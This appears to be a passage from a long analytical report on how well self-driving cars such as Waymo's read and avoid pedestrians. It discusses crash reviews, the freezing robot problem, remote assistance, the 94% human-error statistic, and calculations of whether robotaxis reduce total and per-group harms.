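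The review concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, it was almost always by being too cautious. The Santa Monica collision was the only one of the 78 in which a moving Waymo ran into someone and could plausibly be partly to blame. However, the reviewers relied heavily on Waymo's own descriptions, and their sample would not include a car that cut someone off without causing a serious crash.

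"Excessive caution" also covers some faults that don't involve misreading people. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not qualified to drive on. It stopped in a dangerous place, in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

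The review's closest example of a problem interpreting people happened in Palo Alto in December 2025, when a Waymo turning right stopped in the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist approaching from the pavement. The cyclist entered against a red light, hit the side of the car and went to hospital with minor injuries. In another case, a Zoox stopped in a crosswalk for an oncoming driver, and a scooter rider crossing against the light swerved and hit its rear corner. Both cars seem to have stopped to be safe, but became obstacles because of where they stopped. Braking for a person the car cannot read only helps if the car stops where other people can get past.

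### Why a cautious robot can freeze

A robot can be too cautious to move. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Many robots forecast each person's path separately, then look for a route that avoids all the forecasts. The uncertainty in each forecast grows with time, so in a dense enough crowd the places where people might be cover every route, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

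The arithmetic is unforgiving. If 50 people are standing along a kerb and each independently has a 2% chance of stepping out, the chance that nobody does is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A planner that needs to be 99% sure would never set off. Cutting the 2% to 0.2% would raise the chance only to 90%.

Better forecasts of individuals' movements are not enough. Trautman and Krause argued that a robot could freeze in a crowd even if it knew exactly where everyone would have walked without it there, because those paths may leave no gap for it. People get through crowds because others make room for them. The robot therefore has to forecast its own movements and other people's together, allowing for how each will adjust to the other.

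In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) tested a small robot in a crowded university cafeteria. In 488 runs, a planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't account for people's cooperation was slower and behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

A car can't simply copy the cafeteria robot, because a two-tonne car could run over anyone who fails to make room. Waiting for the crowd to clear is safer, but somebody still has to predict what people will do to judge when it is safe to start moving again.

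### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

The freezing robot problem arises even if everyone is polite. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball (2018) asked what happens when pedestrians take advantage of cars that always yield. He treated a crossing as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but if neither gives way they collide, which is far worse for the pedestrian.

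A simple version of the pedestrian's choice shows why automation might change the result. Let $B$ be the benefit of not waiting, $H$ the harm of a collision, and $q$ the chance that the car fails to stop. Stepping out is worthwhile if

$$B > q \times H$$

Suppose a pedestrian would have to wait ten seconds and considers a collision as bad as waiting a year. Stepping out then makes sense only if $q$ is below about 1 in 3 million. Human drivers are far less reliable than that because some are drunk, looking at a phone or unwilling to stop, so pedestrians often wait even where they have priority. If people believed that a driverless car would always stop, saving almost any amount of time would be enough reason to walk in front of it.

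Millard-Ball thought this could make automated cars slow and unattractive in city centres. He described three possible outcomes, in which pedestrians come to dominate the streets, cities respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or people keep driving themselves because human drivers get through faster. Many pedestrians would welcome the first outcome.

The theory assumes that pedestrians know which cars will yield and trust them completely. Complete trust would be misplaced, because no car can stop for someone who steps out within its stopping distance. A developer can also change how readily its cars give way. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive. That change should make the cars harder to exploit, but it leaves less margin when they misread someone.

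Field evidence for the theory is thin. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed how 67 people dealt with the apparently driverless car. Most managed the encounter smoothly, and trouble arose mainly when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. But people who meet such a car once have had no chance to learn that it always stops, as residents of San Francisco and Phoenix have had years to do.

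Some people exploit the cars. In a video that a Waymo passenger in San Francisco posted in 2024, men stood in front of her car and pestered her for her phone number while the car stayed still. A human driver might have edged forward or reversed. Such incidents show that the weakness exists, but not that ordinary pedestrians have started crossing differently. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and ordinary cars on the same streets, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

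### Telling people what the car will do

A car can make itself easier for pedestrians to read, even if it gets no better at reading them. If a woman at the kerb knows that the car is stopping for her, she is more likely to cross promptly, which leaves less hesitation for the software to interpret. Developers have tried signalling to pedestrians with lights, symbols, text and projected crossings, which engineers call external human–machine interfaces.

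In experiments, people often like these displays. De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, asked 28 people in virtual reality to press a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. When the car was going to yield, they felt safe for more of its approach if it had a display. Participants found text the least ambiguous type of display, though it helps only people who can see it from where they are standing and read the language.

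Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017), in *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, fitted a van with a display and had people decide whether to cross in front of it. Most relied on cues they already used, such as the van's distance and speed. This fits the earlier observations of ordinary traffic, in which pedestrians judged what a vehicle would do mostly from its movement. Slowing early and obviously may therefore provide most of the benefit of a display.

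A display can also be wrong. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2022), people got used to a display that reliably meant the simulated car would yield. When the display later came on but the car kept going, the car hit about a third of them. They had learned to rely on the display and paid less attention to the car's speed.

That result matters a good deal for a car that misreads people, because its display can only show the software's decision. If that decision is based on a mistake, the display passes the mistake on to anyone who reads it. "I am stopping" is a safer message than "you can cross", because the car can't guarantee that a vehicle in the next lane will stop too. Even "I am stopping" may confuse two people on opposite kerbs if it is meant for only one of them.

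Displays might also help the driver behind, who usually can't see why a robotaxi is slowing. Waymo announced in 2024 that its roof display would show a pedestrian symbol to traffic behind when the car was giving way. The six rear-end crashes in the review happened after that announcement, so the display is a partial remedy at best.

### Asking a person for help

A stationary car that can't interpret a scene can refer it to a remote worker. In principle, this adds human judgement where the software is weakest. Looking at the camera feed, the worker can tell that a police officer is waving the car through, or that a man at the kerb is waiting for a bus.

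Remote assistance only works when there is time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the cars initiate each request and can reject the advice. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, an answer takes seconds on average, the software keeps driving in the meantime, and the requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time. In Santa Monica, the girl was probably in view for about one second before the impact. Afterwards, a remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

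Companies differ in how much a remote worker can do. Waymo says in its letter that it has never used remote driving on the road, though it has a tool for moving a stranded car off a fast road at 2 mph. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to say how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure confidential and said its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The California figures partly fill the gap, with about 4 stops for help per 100 Waymo rides in the third quarter of 2026. Neither source gives the number of requests that concern a person's behaviour rather than, say, a blocked road, so we can't use them to measure how often the cars fail to read people.

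Markey's office worries about the delay in transmitting data, which averages 100 to 300 milliseconds one way among the companies that gave a figure. That delay would matter if a person were driving the car remotely. When the person only advises the car, the seconds they spend looking and thinking matter much more, and a scene with pedestrians can change completely in that time.

Remote help also depends on cars needing it at different times. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request takes a worker 30 seconds, 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next one will wait more than four minutes.

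Something like this happened in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. It was arguably both, since software that could handle more dark junctions without confirmation would have sent fewer requests.

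Stopping is the usual fallback when no answer comes. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a late or missing answer not make a truck unsafe, so the truck would pull off the road (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). That is sensible for one vehicle, but during the blackout some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

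Remote help can also be too slow for an emergency. During the mass shooting in Austin, a police officer had to drive away a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance, Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

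Sometimes the remote worker gives the wrong answer. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, after the recall, had been the first vehicle to stop for it. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the worker answered "No", although the bus had its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then drove on, and nobody was hurt.

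All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. It may well do so when the sensors detect a cyclist in the path a worker suggests. But the Austin car requested help because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. The safeguard is weakest when the car most needs help, and that would include questions about what a pedestrian wants.

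Markey's office also asks whether the worker held a US driving licence, since half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines. Lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation for the mistake, because the NTSB places this worker in Michigan. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, even though their drivers were at the scene. In this case the software's first response was better than the judgement of the remote worker and several drivers.

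The problem evidently continued. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA uses recall queries to check whether a recall has worked.

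## How does the division of strengths affect the case that automation will reduce accidents?

Waymo's injury record is much better evidence that automation will reduce accidents than the popular claim that human error causes about 94% of crashes. The 94% figure comes from a survey that wasn't designed to measure what software would prevent, so it doesn't show that cars without human drivers would prevent nearly all crashes. On Waymo's figures, its cars could hit pedestrians several times as often as human drivers do and still have fewer injury crashes in total. The margin is smaller for deaths, and it may not hold for other companies or after a large increase in driving.

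### Where the 94% comes from

NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) summarises a survey of American crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators visited the scenes of 5,470 crashes and normally chose one "critical reason" for each. They assigned it to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, with about 2% each for the vehicle, the environment and unknown reasons. Of the drivers' errors, 41% were failures to notice something and 33% were bad decisions, including false assumptions about what other people would do.

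The critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain of events, and NHTSA warns against interpreting it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver turns at a badly lit junction and hits a man in dark clothes, an investigator might well record that the driver failed to look properly, but a street light or a lower speed limit could also have prevented the collision. NHTSA's investigators inspected vehicles mainly from the outside, so they probably missed some mechanical faults.

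Officials left out the warning when they repeated the figure. Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, wrote that human error was the major factor in 94% of all fatal crashes, as Popular Science points out. But the survey covered crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight in which at least one vehicle needed towing and someone called an ambulance, rather than fatal crashes specifically, according to Mueller's *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022). It therefore left out the early hours, when drunk driving is common, and presumably missed many pedestrian crashes, because a car that hits a person can often still drive away.

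Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them with software wouldn't cut crashes to 6% of the current number, because the software will make errors of its own. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving* lists as a myth the inference from the 94% figure that automated cars would be almost 20 times safer. If every car drove itself and investigators used the same method, they would probably assign most of the critical reasons to software.

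Some of those errors would be ones that people rarely make. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, estimates that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or disengage are routine for people. That was a rough figure in an interview, but it shows why the comparison has to include how often each kind of driver makes errors, as well as a list of human errors. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes, so software has to be very reliable just to match them.

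### A forecast of one third

IIHS made a more careful estimate from the same survey. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) sorts the drivers' errors into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% (with no other type of error) |
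| Incapacitation | alcohol, drugs, sleep, a medical emergency | 10% |
| Predicting | misjudging a gap, a vehicle's speed or what someone will do | 17% |
| Planning and deciding | driving too fast, following too closely, breaking traffic law | 41% |
| Execution | a wrong or inadequate evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |

The last three shares overlap because a crash can involve several errors. Mueller and colleagues imagined that every vehicle on the road was automated and had perfect sensors. Such vehicles would prevent the crashes that involved an incapacitated driver or only sensing errors, which together made up 33%. The other 67% could remain if designers let the cars take the same risks as people. IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) says that avoiding these crashes would require developers to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for example by making cars drive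 more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians.

Developers objected that they already intended to do this. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), from a coalition that includes self-driving companies, pointed out that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. The study had found speeding in 23% of crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%. PAVE added these to the original third and concluded that automation would prevent 72%. That sum assumes that no crash involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre, and that obeying the law would have prevented each of these crashes whatever else went wrong. PAVE argued more convincingly that riders wouldn't get to choose speed over safety. Its blog post, covered in Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020),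 said that no developer had "even hinted" at offering that choice.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, thought even a third was too generous, because cars with cameras, radar and lidar can still miss obstacles. Transport Topics' *Study*, which reports her view, also quotes Jessica Cicchino of IIHS as saying automated cars would prevent fewer crashes while they shared the road with human drivers.

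The developers' forecast has proved more accurate for Waymo. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and IIHS's own 2026 study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, both in traffic made up almost entirely of human drivers. These results don't refute the 2020 study, which estimated what would happen if automated cars took risks like people. Waymo's cars are designed to keep to the speed limit, so they avoid many of the planning errors that Mueller and colleagues thought might persist.

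Sharing the road with people limits how much automation can reduce accidents, as Cicchino expected. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often than human-driven cars. Better software can prevent most crashes in which a Waymo hits the vehicle ahead, but being hit from behind depends largely on the other driver.

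The 2020 study also gives a rough limit on how much poor prediction could matter. If an automated driving system prevented every other crash but was no better than people at predicting what others will do, total crashes would still fall by 83%. Crashes caused by poor prediction would have to become about six times as common to cancel that gain. But the prediction errors in the survey mainly involve other vehicles, so it is weak evidence about pedestrians.

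### Adding up the situations

Waymo's own crash counts allow a more direct calculation. Like the overall crash rate, the expected number of crashes $N$ is a sum over driving situations, this time of the miles driven in each ($E_s$) multiplied by its crash rate:

$$N = \sum_s E_s \, r_s$$

Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1,023 injury crashes, 93 of them with pedestrians. Waymo had about 182, including 7 with pedestrians and 175 of other kinds. Keeping the 175 fixed and replacing the 7 with higher numbers shows how much a weakness with pedestrians would affect the comparison.

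| Waymo's rate of pedestrian injury crashes | Pedestrian crashes | All injury crashes | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 7 | 182 | −82% |
| Same as human drivers | 93 | 268 | −74% |
| Twice the human rate | 186 | 361 | −65% |
| Five times the human rate | 465 | 640 | −37% |

If $k$ is the multiple of the human rate, the gain disappears when

$$175 + 93k = 1{,}023$$

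which gives a $k$ of about 9. Waymo's cars would have to injure pedestrians nine times as often as human drivers do before their total was as high.

Misreading would affect only some of these encounters. If 5% of the 93 crashes involved someone behaving unusually, the cars would have to be about 180 times as dangerous as human drivers around such people to cancel the gain. So the cars could be far more dangerous than human drivers around these people and still be safer overall, at least for injuries. The calculation also allows for some indirect harm, because the 175 include crashes in which a Waymo braked for a pedestrian and was hit from behind by another driver.

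### Counting deaths instead

A count of injury crashes treats a bruise and a death alike. Pedestrians make up 9% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but IIHS reported in 2020 that they accounted for nearly a fifth of US road deaths. Weighting by deaths therefore makes a weakness with pedestrians more costly. Waymo's crashes of other kinds are about 19% of the 930 expected from human drivers. If $p$ is the share of deaths that are pedestrians, and other deaths fall as much as other injury crashes have, then

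$$\frac{\text{deaths with Waymo}}{\text{deaths with human drivers}} = 0.19\,(1 - p) + k\,p$$

| | Injury crashes | Deaths, if 20% are pedestrians | Deaths, if 40% are pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction if the cars hit pedestrians at the human rate | 74% | 65% | 49% |
| Multiple of the human rate that cancels the gain | 9.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The 40% is an illustrative figure for a dense district with few fast roads, where pedestrians make up a larger share of deaths. There, the cars would lose their whole advantage if they killed pedestrians just over twice as often as human drivers do. This looks unlikely, because Waymo's pedestrian injury rate is 93% below the human rate, but there have still been too few deaths to check.

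The assumption about other deaths could be wrong too. Liu suspects that robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a crash of a given force deadlier. In the IIHS study, 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos in police-reportable crashes had at least one unbelted person.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a simple calculation from the deaths so far. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, or one per 64 million miles, though Zipper says they weren't directly responsible for either. The figure for American drivers in general is one death per 80 million miles. Comparing the two rates is unfair to Waymo because one counts crashed vehicles and the other counts deaths, and one death can involve several vehicles. At the rate in IIHS's city data, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over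 the distance Waymo drove. Raifman says that Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a clear conclusion.

### Which human driver?

The 82% figure compares Waymo with all human drivers, not just attentive ones. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but the crash rate of attentive drivers can only be estimated roughly, and two ways of estimating it give quite different results.

One way to compare Waymo's cars with attentive drivers is to remove the third of crashes that Mueller and colleagues attributed to incapacitation or to sensing errors alone. That lowers the human figure from 1,023 injury crashes to about 685, and Waymo's 182 is 73% lower. Another way is to remove the 69% linked to alcohol, speeding, distraction or drowsiness, as in the earlier estimate for pedestrians. That leaves about 317 crashes and reduces Waymo's advantage to 43%, which is probably an underestimate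 because the 69% is a share of deaths rather than injury crashes. Waymo's cars therefore probably have fewer injury crashes than attentive people, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure.

How much a robotaxi reduces total accidents depends on which driver it replaces. The benefit is much larger than average if a man who has been drinking takes a Waymo instead of driving home, and smaller if the Waymo replaces a sober professional driver.

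A recent report from a group called Impact NYC concluded that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter on transport, says the claim about serious crashes is wrong. The claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's record in other cities, where it had 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected from average drivers. New York's for-hire drivers would have to be roughly 20 times safer than average to beat that. More likely, the two sets of data count different things.

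Self-driving cars can also fairly be compared with people driving modern cars that have driver assistance. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. That would prevent about 12% of the total, far less than Waymo's 82%. But carmakers can fit emergency braking to every new car, whereas Waymo's entire mileage so far is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year. A 12% reduction across all driving would prevent as many crashes as an 82% reduction on 15% of it. Waymo says society doesn't have to choose between the two. The technologies are compatible, but officials' time and public money are limited.

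### Other places, companies and software

Waymo's record comes from mild conditions in some respects. Its cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, which Liu thinks makes the comparison with human drivers unfair. The human benchmark leaves out freeways but includes other fast roads. In the IIHS data, at least 37% of human drivers' crashes off freeways were on roads with limits of 45 mph or more, compared with 6% of Waymo's. Weighting the benchmark by location should correct for some of this difference, but perhaps not all. The record also can't show how the cars would do on a rural highway or in a Minnesota winter, when snow can hide lane markings and pedestrians may walk in the road because the pavement is blocked. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations.

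In his article, Zipper argues that it is too early to say whether robotaxis are safer than people. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that he conflates robotaxis in general with Waymo, and that cities have to decide about Waymo in particular. The reply is right about Waymo on injuries, but a state law that allows driverless cars may admit every company that meets its conditions, including ones with cheaper sensors or less testing.

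The effect on total accidents depends on how much each company drives. Suppose Waymo's cars crash at 18% of the human rate and a cheaper competitor's crash at twice the human rate. If the competitor drove 45% of the automated miles, the average would equal the human rate. Nobody has shown that any current company is that dangerous, but published data can't rule it out for most of them.

Software updates create a similar problem within one company. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since earlier miles may be weak evidence about the new version. Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every change in where the cars operate raises the same doubt. Discarding all earlier evidence seems too strict, because successive versions share most of their design and Waymo tests each one before release.

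A large fleet would also reveal a general failure quickly. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 4 million miles a week. If an update made its cars only as safe as human drivers, injury crashes would jump from about 3 a week to 15, which the company could hardly miss. A doubling of pedestrian injury crashes alone, from about five a year to ten, would be much harder to notice, and it could take a year or so to distinguish from chance.

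### More driving

A lower crash rate per mile reduces the number of crashes only if total mileage doesn't rise enough to offset it. Robotaxis can add miles by driving empty between passengers and by attracting people who would have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) reports that experts expect this extra driving in New York, where many people use public transport.

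Waymo argues on its safety page that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service increased crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That figure is too low, because if the cars crash 82% less per mile, they could drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before crashes rose. But this holds only for miles that replace human driving. If a passenger takes a robotaxi instead of a bus that would have run anyway, the ride adds crash risk, however good the software is.

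Let $q$ be the share of robotaxi miles that replace miles someone would otherwise have driven. Since Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human one, its service reduces injury crashes if

$$q > 0.18$$

That is harder to meet than it sounds, because empty driving uses up much of the margin. Koopman told Zipper that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. The table is based on that share and on the assumption that riders who would otherwise have gone by car would have driven themselves by the same route.

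| Riders who would otherwise have driven | Share of robotaxi miles replacing human driving | Change in injury crashes per 100 million robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | −121 |
| Half | 25% | −27 |
| A third | 17% | +4 |

So a car with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile could still leave the total number of injury crashes about the same. The table understates Waymo's safety benefit, because many of its riders would probably have taken an Uber or Lyft, whose drivers also cover miles without passengers. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than those services, a much smaller difference than the one in the table. For riders who switch from Uber, nearly the whole safety gain should remain. The calculation also leaves out the risks people face on buses and on foot.

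Private automated cars could increase driving further, since owners could work or sleep on the way, send the car on errands, or travel when they can't drive themselves. A National Academies report cites an estimate that household mileage would rise by 2% to 47%. If every car were automated and 10% safer per mile, a 47% increase in mileage would mean 32% more crashes. If they were 82% safer, the same increase would still leave 74% fewer crashes. Extra travel is therefore a strong objection to cars slightly safer than people, but a weaker one to cars as safe as Waymo's seem to be.

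Public transport remains safer than both human-driven and self-driving cars. Streetsblog USA cites a figure that drivers die at 10 times the rate of transit riders, and Streetsblog NYC says transit is 95% safer, which implies 20 times the rate. If Waymo reduced deaths by the same 82% as injury crashes, its cars would still be about two to four times as deadly as transit. Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* for judging road safety by deaths per person instead of per mile, which would capture the effect of extra driving. But this measure leaves out the value of the added journeys, such as those of a blind person who can now travel alone.

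### How soon to deploy

RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known argument for accepting imperfect automated cars. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves modelled US road deaths under 500 combinations of assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve and how much people drive. Over 15 years, allowing the cars at 10% saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the combinations. Over 30 years, it saved more lives in all of them, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

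RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. People adopt these cars faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

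A simplified version of the model shows where the difference comes from. The lives saved in a year are roughly

$$\text{deaths without automation} \times \text{share of miles automated} \times \text{reduction per mile}$$

With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of the miles would save 400 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save 28,800. Over twenty years, the second rate would save 576,000 lives, close to the gap of 520,000 between RAND's two examples. Nearly all the benefit of deploying early therefore comes from getting much safer cars into widespread use sooner, rather than from the small initial advantage.

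The argument therefore depends on whether early deployment really does bring that stage forward. Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster as they drive more miles. That is plausible, but developers can also learn from simulation and from test cars with a safety driver, which would make waiting less costly. RAND says its model doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve, and only works out the consequences of whatever its users assume. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving company at the time, and says this had no influence on the report.)

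Waymo's record fits neither of RAND's examples well. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and earlier studies they cite found rates 64% below for Google's original project and 55% below for Waymo. The studies used different methods, and the cars have since moved to new areas, which may hide some improvement. Still, these figures show no long period in which the cars were barely safer than people. Waymo already meets the stricter 75% standard on injury crashes, so the choice RAND posed now matters mostly for Waymo's competitors.

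Kalra herself saw a risk in deploying too soon. A backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would have, so she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly safer than human drivers and nearly perfect. Cruise's closure after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco partly supports her concern, although Waymo kept expanding.

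Koopman objects that immature software could make roads more dangerous for a long time. He says society accepts 18-year-old drivers because there are few of them and they soon become safer. Neither reason would apply to a city full of cars that drove like 18-year-olds. RAND's case is for cars that are safer than average from the start, so this objection doesn't quite answer it. But it is a good reply to anyone who would let cars start any less safe because they can learn on the road.

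In December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin made a newer argument for deploying self-driving cars quickly. He compared Waymo's results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment obviously works, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust* (2025). The analogy is reasonable for injuries in the cities where Waymo has driven most. It is weaker elsewhere, because a drug stays the same after the trial, while Waymo keeps changing its software and expanding to new places.

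RAND's permissive policy is also hard to apply because nobody could tell when a car had met its standard. At the crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, a fleet would have to drive about 100 million miles to have an even chance of showing that it had 10% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Showing 10% fewer deaths would take about 35 billion miles at the national death rate RAND used in 2016. A regulator who wanted proof of a 10% improvement before allowing driverless cars would have to let them drive that far first, or rely on simulations and tests with safety drivers.

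## Is a lower total enough if the remaining harms differ?

A self-driving fleet could injure far fewer people than human drivers would and still injure different people, or injure some in ways a careful driver would have avoided. People who accept the same crash figures can disagree about whether this matters. Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians too, so the conflict is smaller than it looks for pedestrians as a whole. But the figures can't show that every smaller group is safer, and none of the legal standards discussed here clearly treats a lower total as enough.

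### The case for counting only the total

Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 100 people over some period, and an automated fleet covering the same miles would kill 20. Keeping the fleet off the road because of how those 20 would die means accepting 80 more deaths. Nobody can identify the people the fleet would save, but their lives matter as much as those of the 20 it would kill.

The best version of this argument is that people who didn't know which of them would be victims would each choose the lower total for themselves, because it gives them a smaller risk. They would do so even if the 20 victims were all people whom human drivers would have spared. The argument therefore doesn't depend on trading one person's life for another's.

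The argument is weaker when people know in advance that they are likely to do worse. A wheelchair user who learns that the software often fails to recognise wheelchairs can compare her own risk with and without the cars, and it may be higher with them. She therefore has no reason to judge the cars as if she might be anyone.

We can also accept a technology for its lower total and still require particular faults to be fixed. Early American airbags saved far more people than they killed, but they did kill some children and small adults. The lives saved justified keeping airbags, and regulators had carmakers redesign them to reduce the danger.

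### Protecting each group, and matching a careful driver

One additional condition is that the cars must not raise the risk for any group. If $r_g$ is the rate at which members of group $g$ are injured, this requires

$$r_g^{\text{ADS}} \le r_g^{\text{human}} \quad \text{for every group } g$$

This test does not require every group to gain equally. A car that cut injuries to adults by 90% and injuries to children by 50% would pass. The smaller benefit to children is a reason to improve how the car responds to them, but banning it would leave them worse off.

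The condition is hard to check because people can be divided into groups in many ways. If a regulator tested 20 groups whose risk had not changed, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group appeared worse off. Regulators would therefore have to choose the groups in advance, and the smallest ones would have too few injuries to measure.

Another condition is that a self-driving car must avoid the harms that an ordinary careful driver would avoid. This condition is based on what a driver owes to each person on the road. A man who drives past a crossing guard and hits a child can't excuse himself by pointing to thirty years without a crash, and it is hard to see why a company should be able to excuse itself by pointing to its fleet's average safety record.

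Software and people make different driving mistakes. A fleet might prevent ten crashes that careful drivers would have had and cause one that they would have avoided. Withdrawing the fleet would then mean nine more crashes. Such a crash therefore seems a better reason to make the company repair the fault and compensate the victim than to take the cars off the road, unless the fault causes enough harm to cancel the gain.

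### Risk that pedestrians did not choose

On one view, a company needs a better justification for endangering pedestrians than for endangering its robotaxi passengers. Passengers choose the risk in return for a ride. Pedestrians face it without choosing it or getting a ride, and they can avoid it only by staying off streets where the cars drive.

But human drivers also impose risk on her without her consent. If the robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, she is safer, and objecting only to the robotaxi would leave her with the larger risk. According to Waymo's figures, its cars injure pedestrians about 8% as often as human drivers, so its service should reduce pedestrian injuries as long as more than 8% of its miles replace human driving, which is fairly easy to achieve.

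The objection is stronger against companies that don't publish their mileage, because they can't show pedestrians that their risk has fallen. It also raises the questions of who decides and whether pedestrians are told. In October 2026, Japan proposed technical requirements for a lamp that would mark vehicles driving themselves. About 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making automated driving visible from outside, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules. With a lamp, people could be more careful around the cars, but they still couldn't refuse the risk.

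### Whom do pedestrian detectors miss?

The best-documented differences between groups of pedestrians are in how often systems detect them, rather than how well systems judge their intentions. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight publicly available detectors on street images from four datasets. They labelled pedestrians by apparent age and gender, used existing skin-tone labels for one American dataset, and counted how often each detector missed people in each group.

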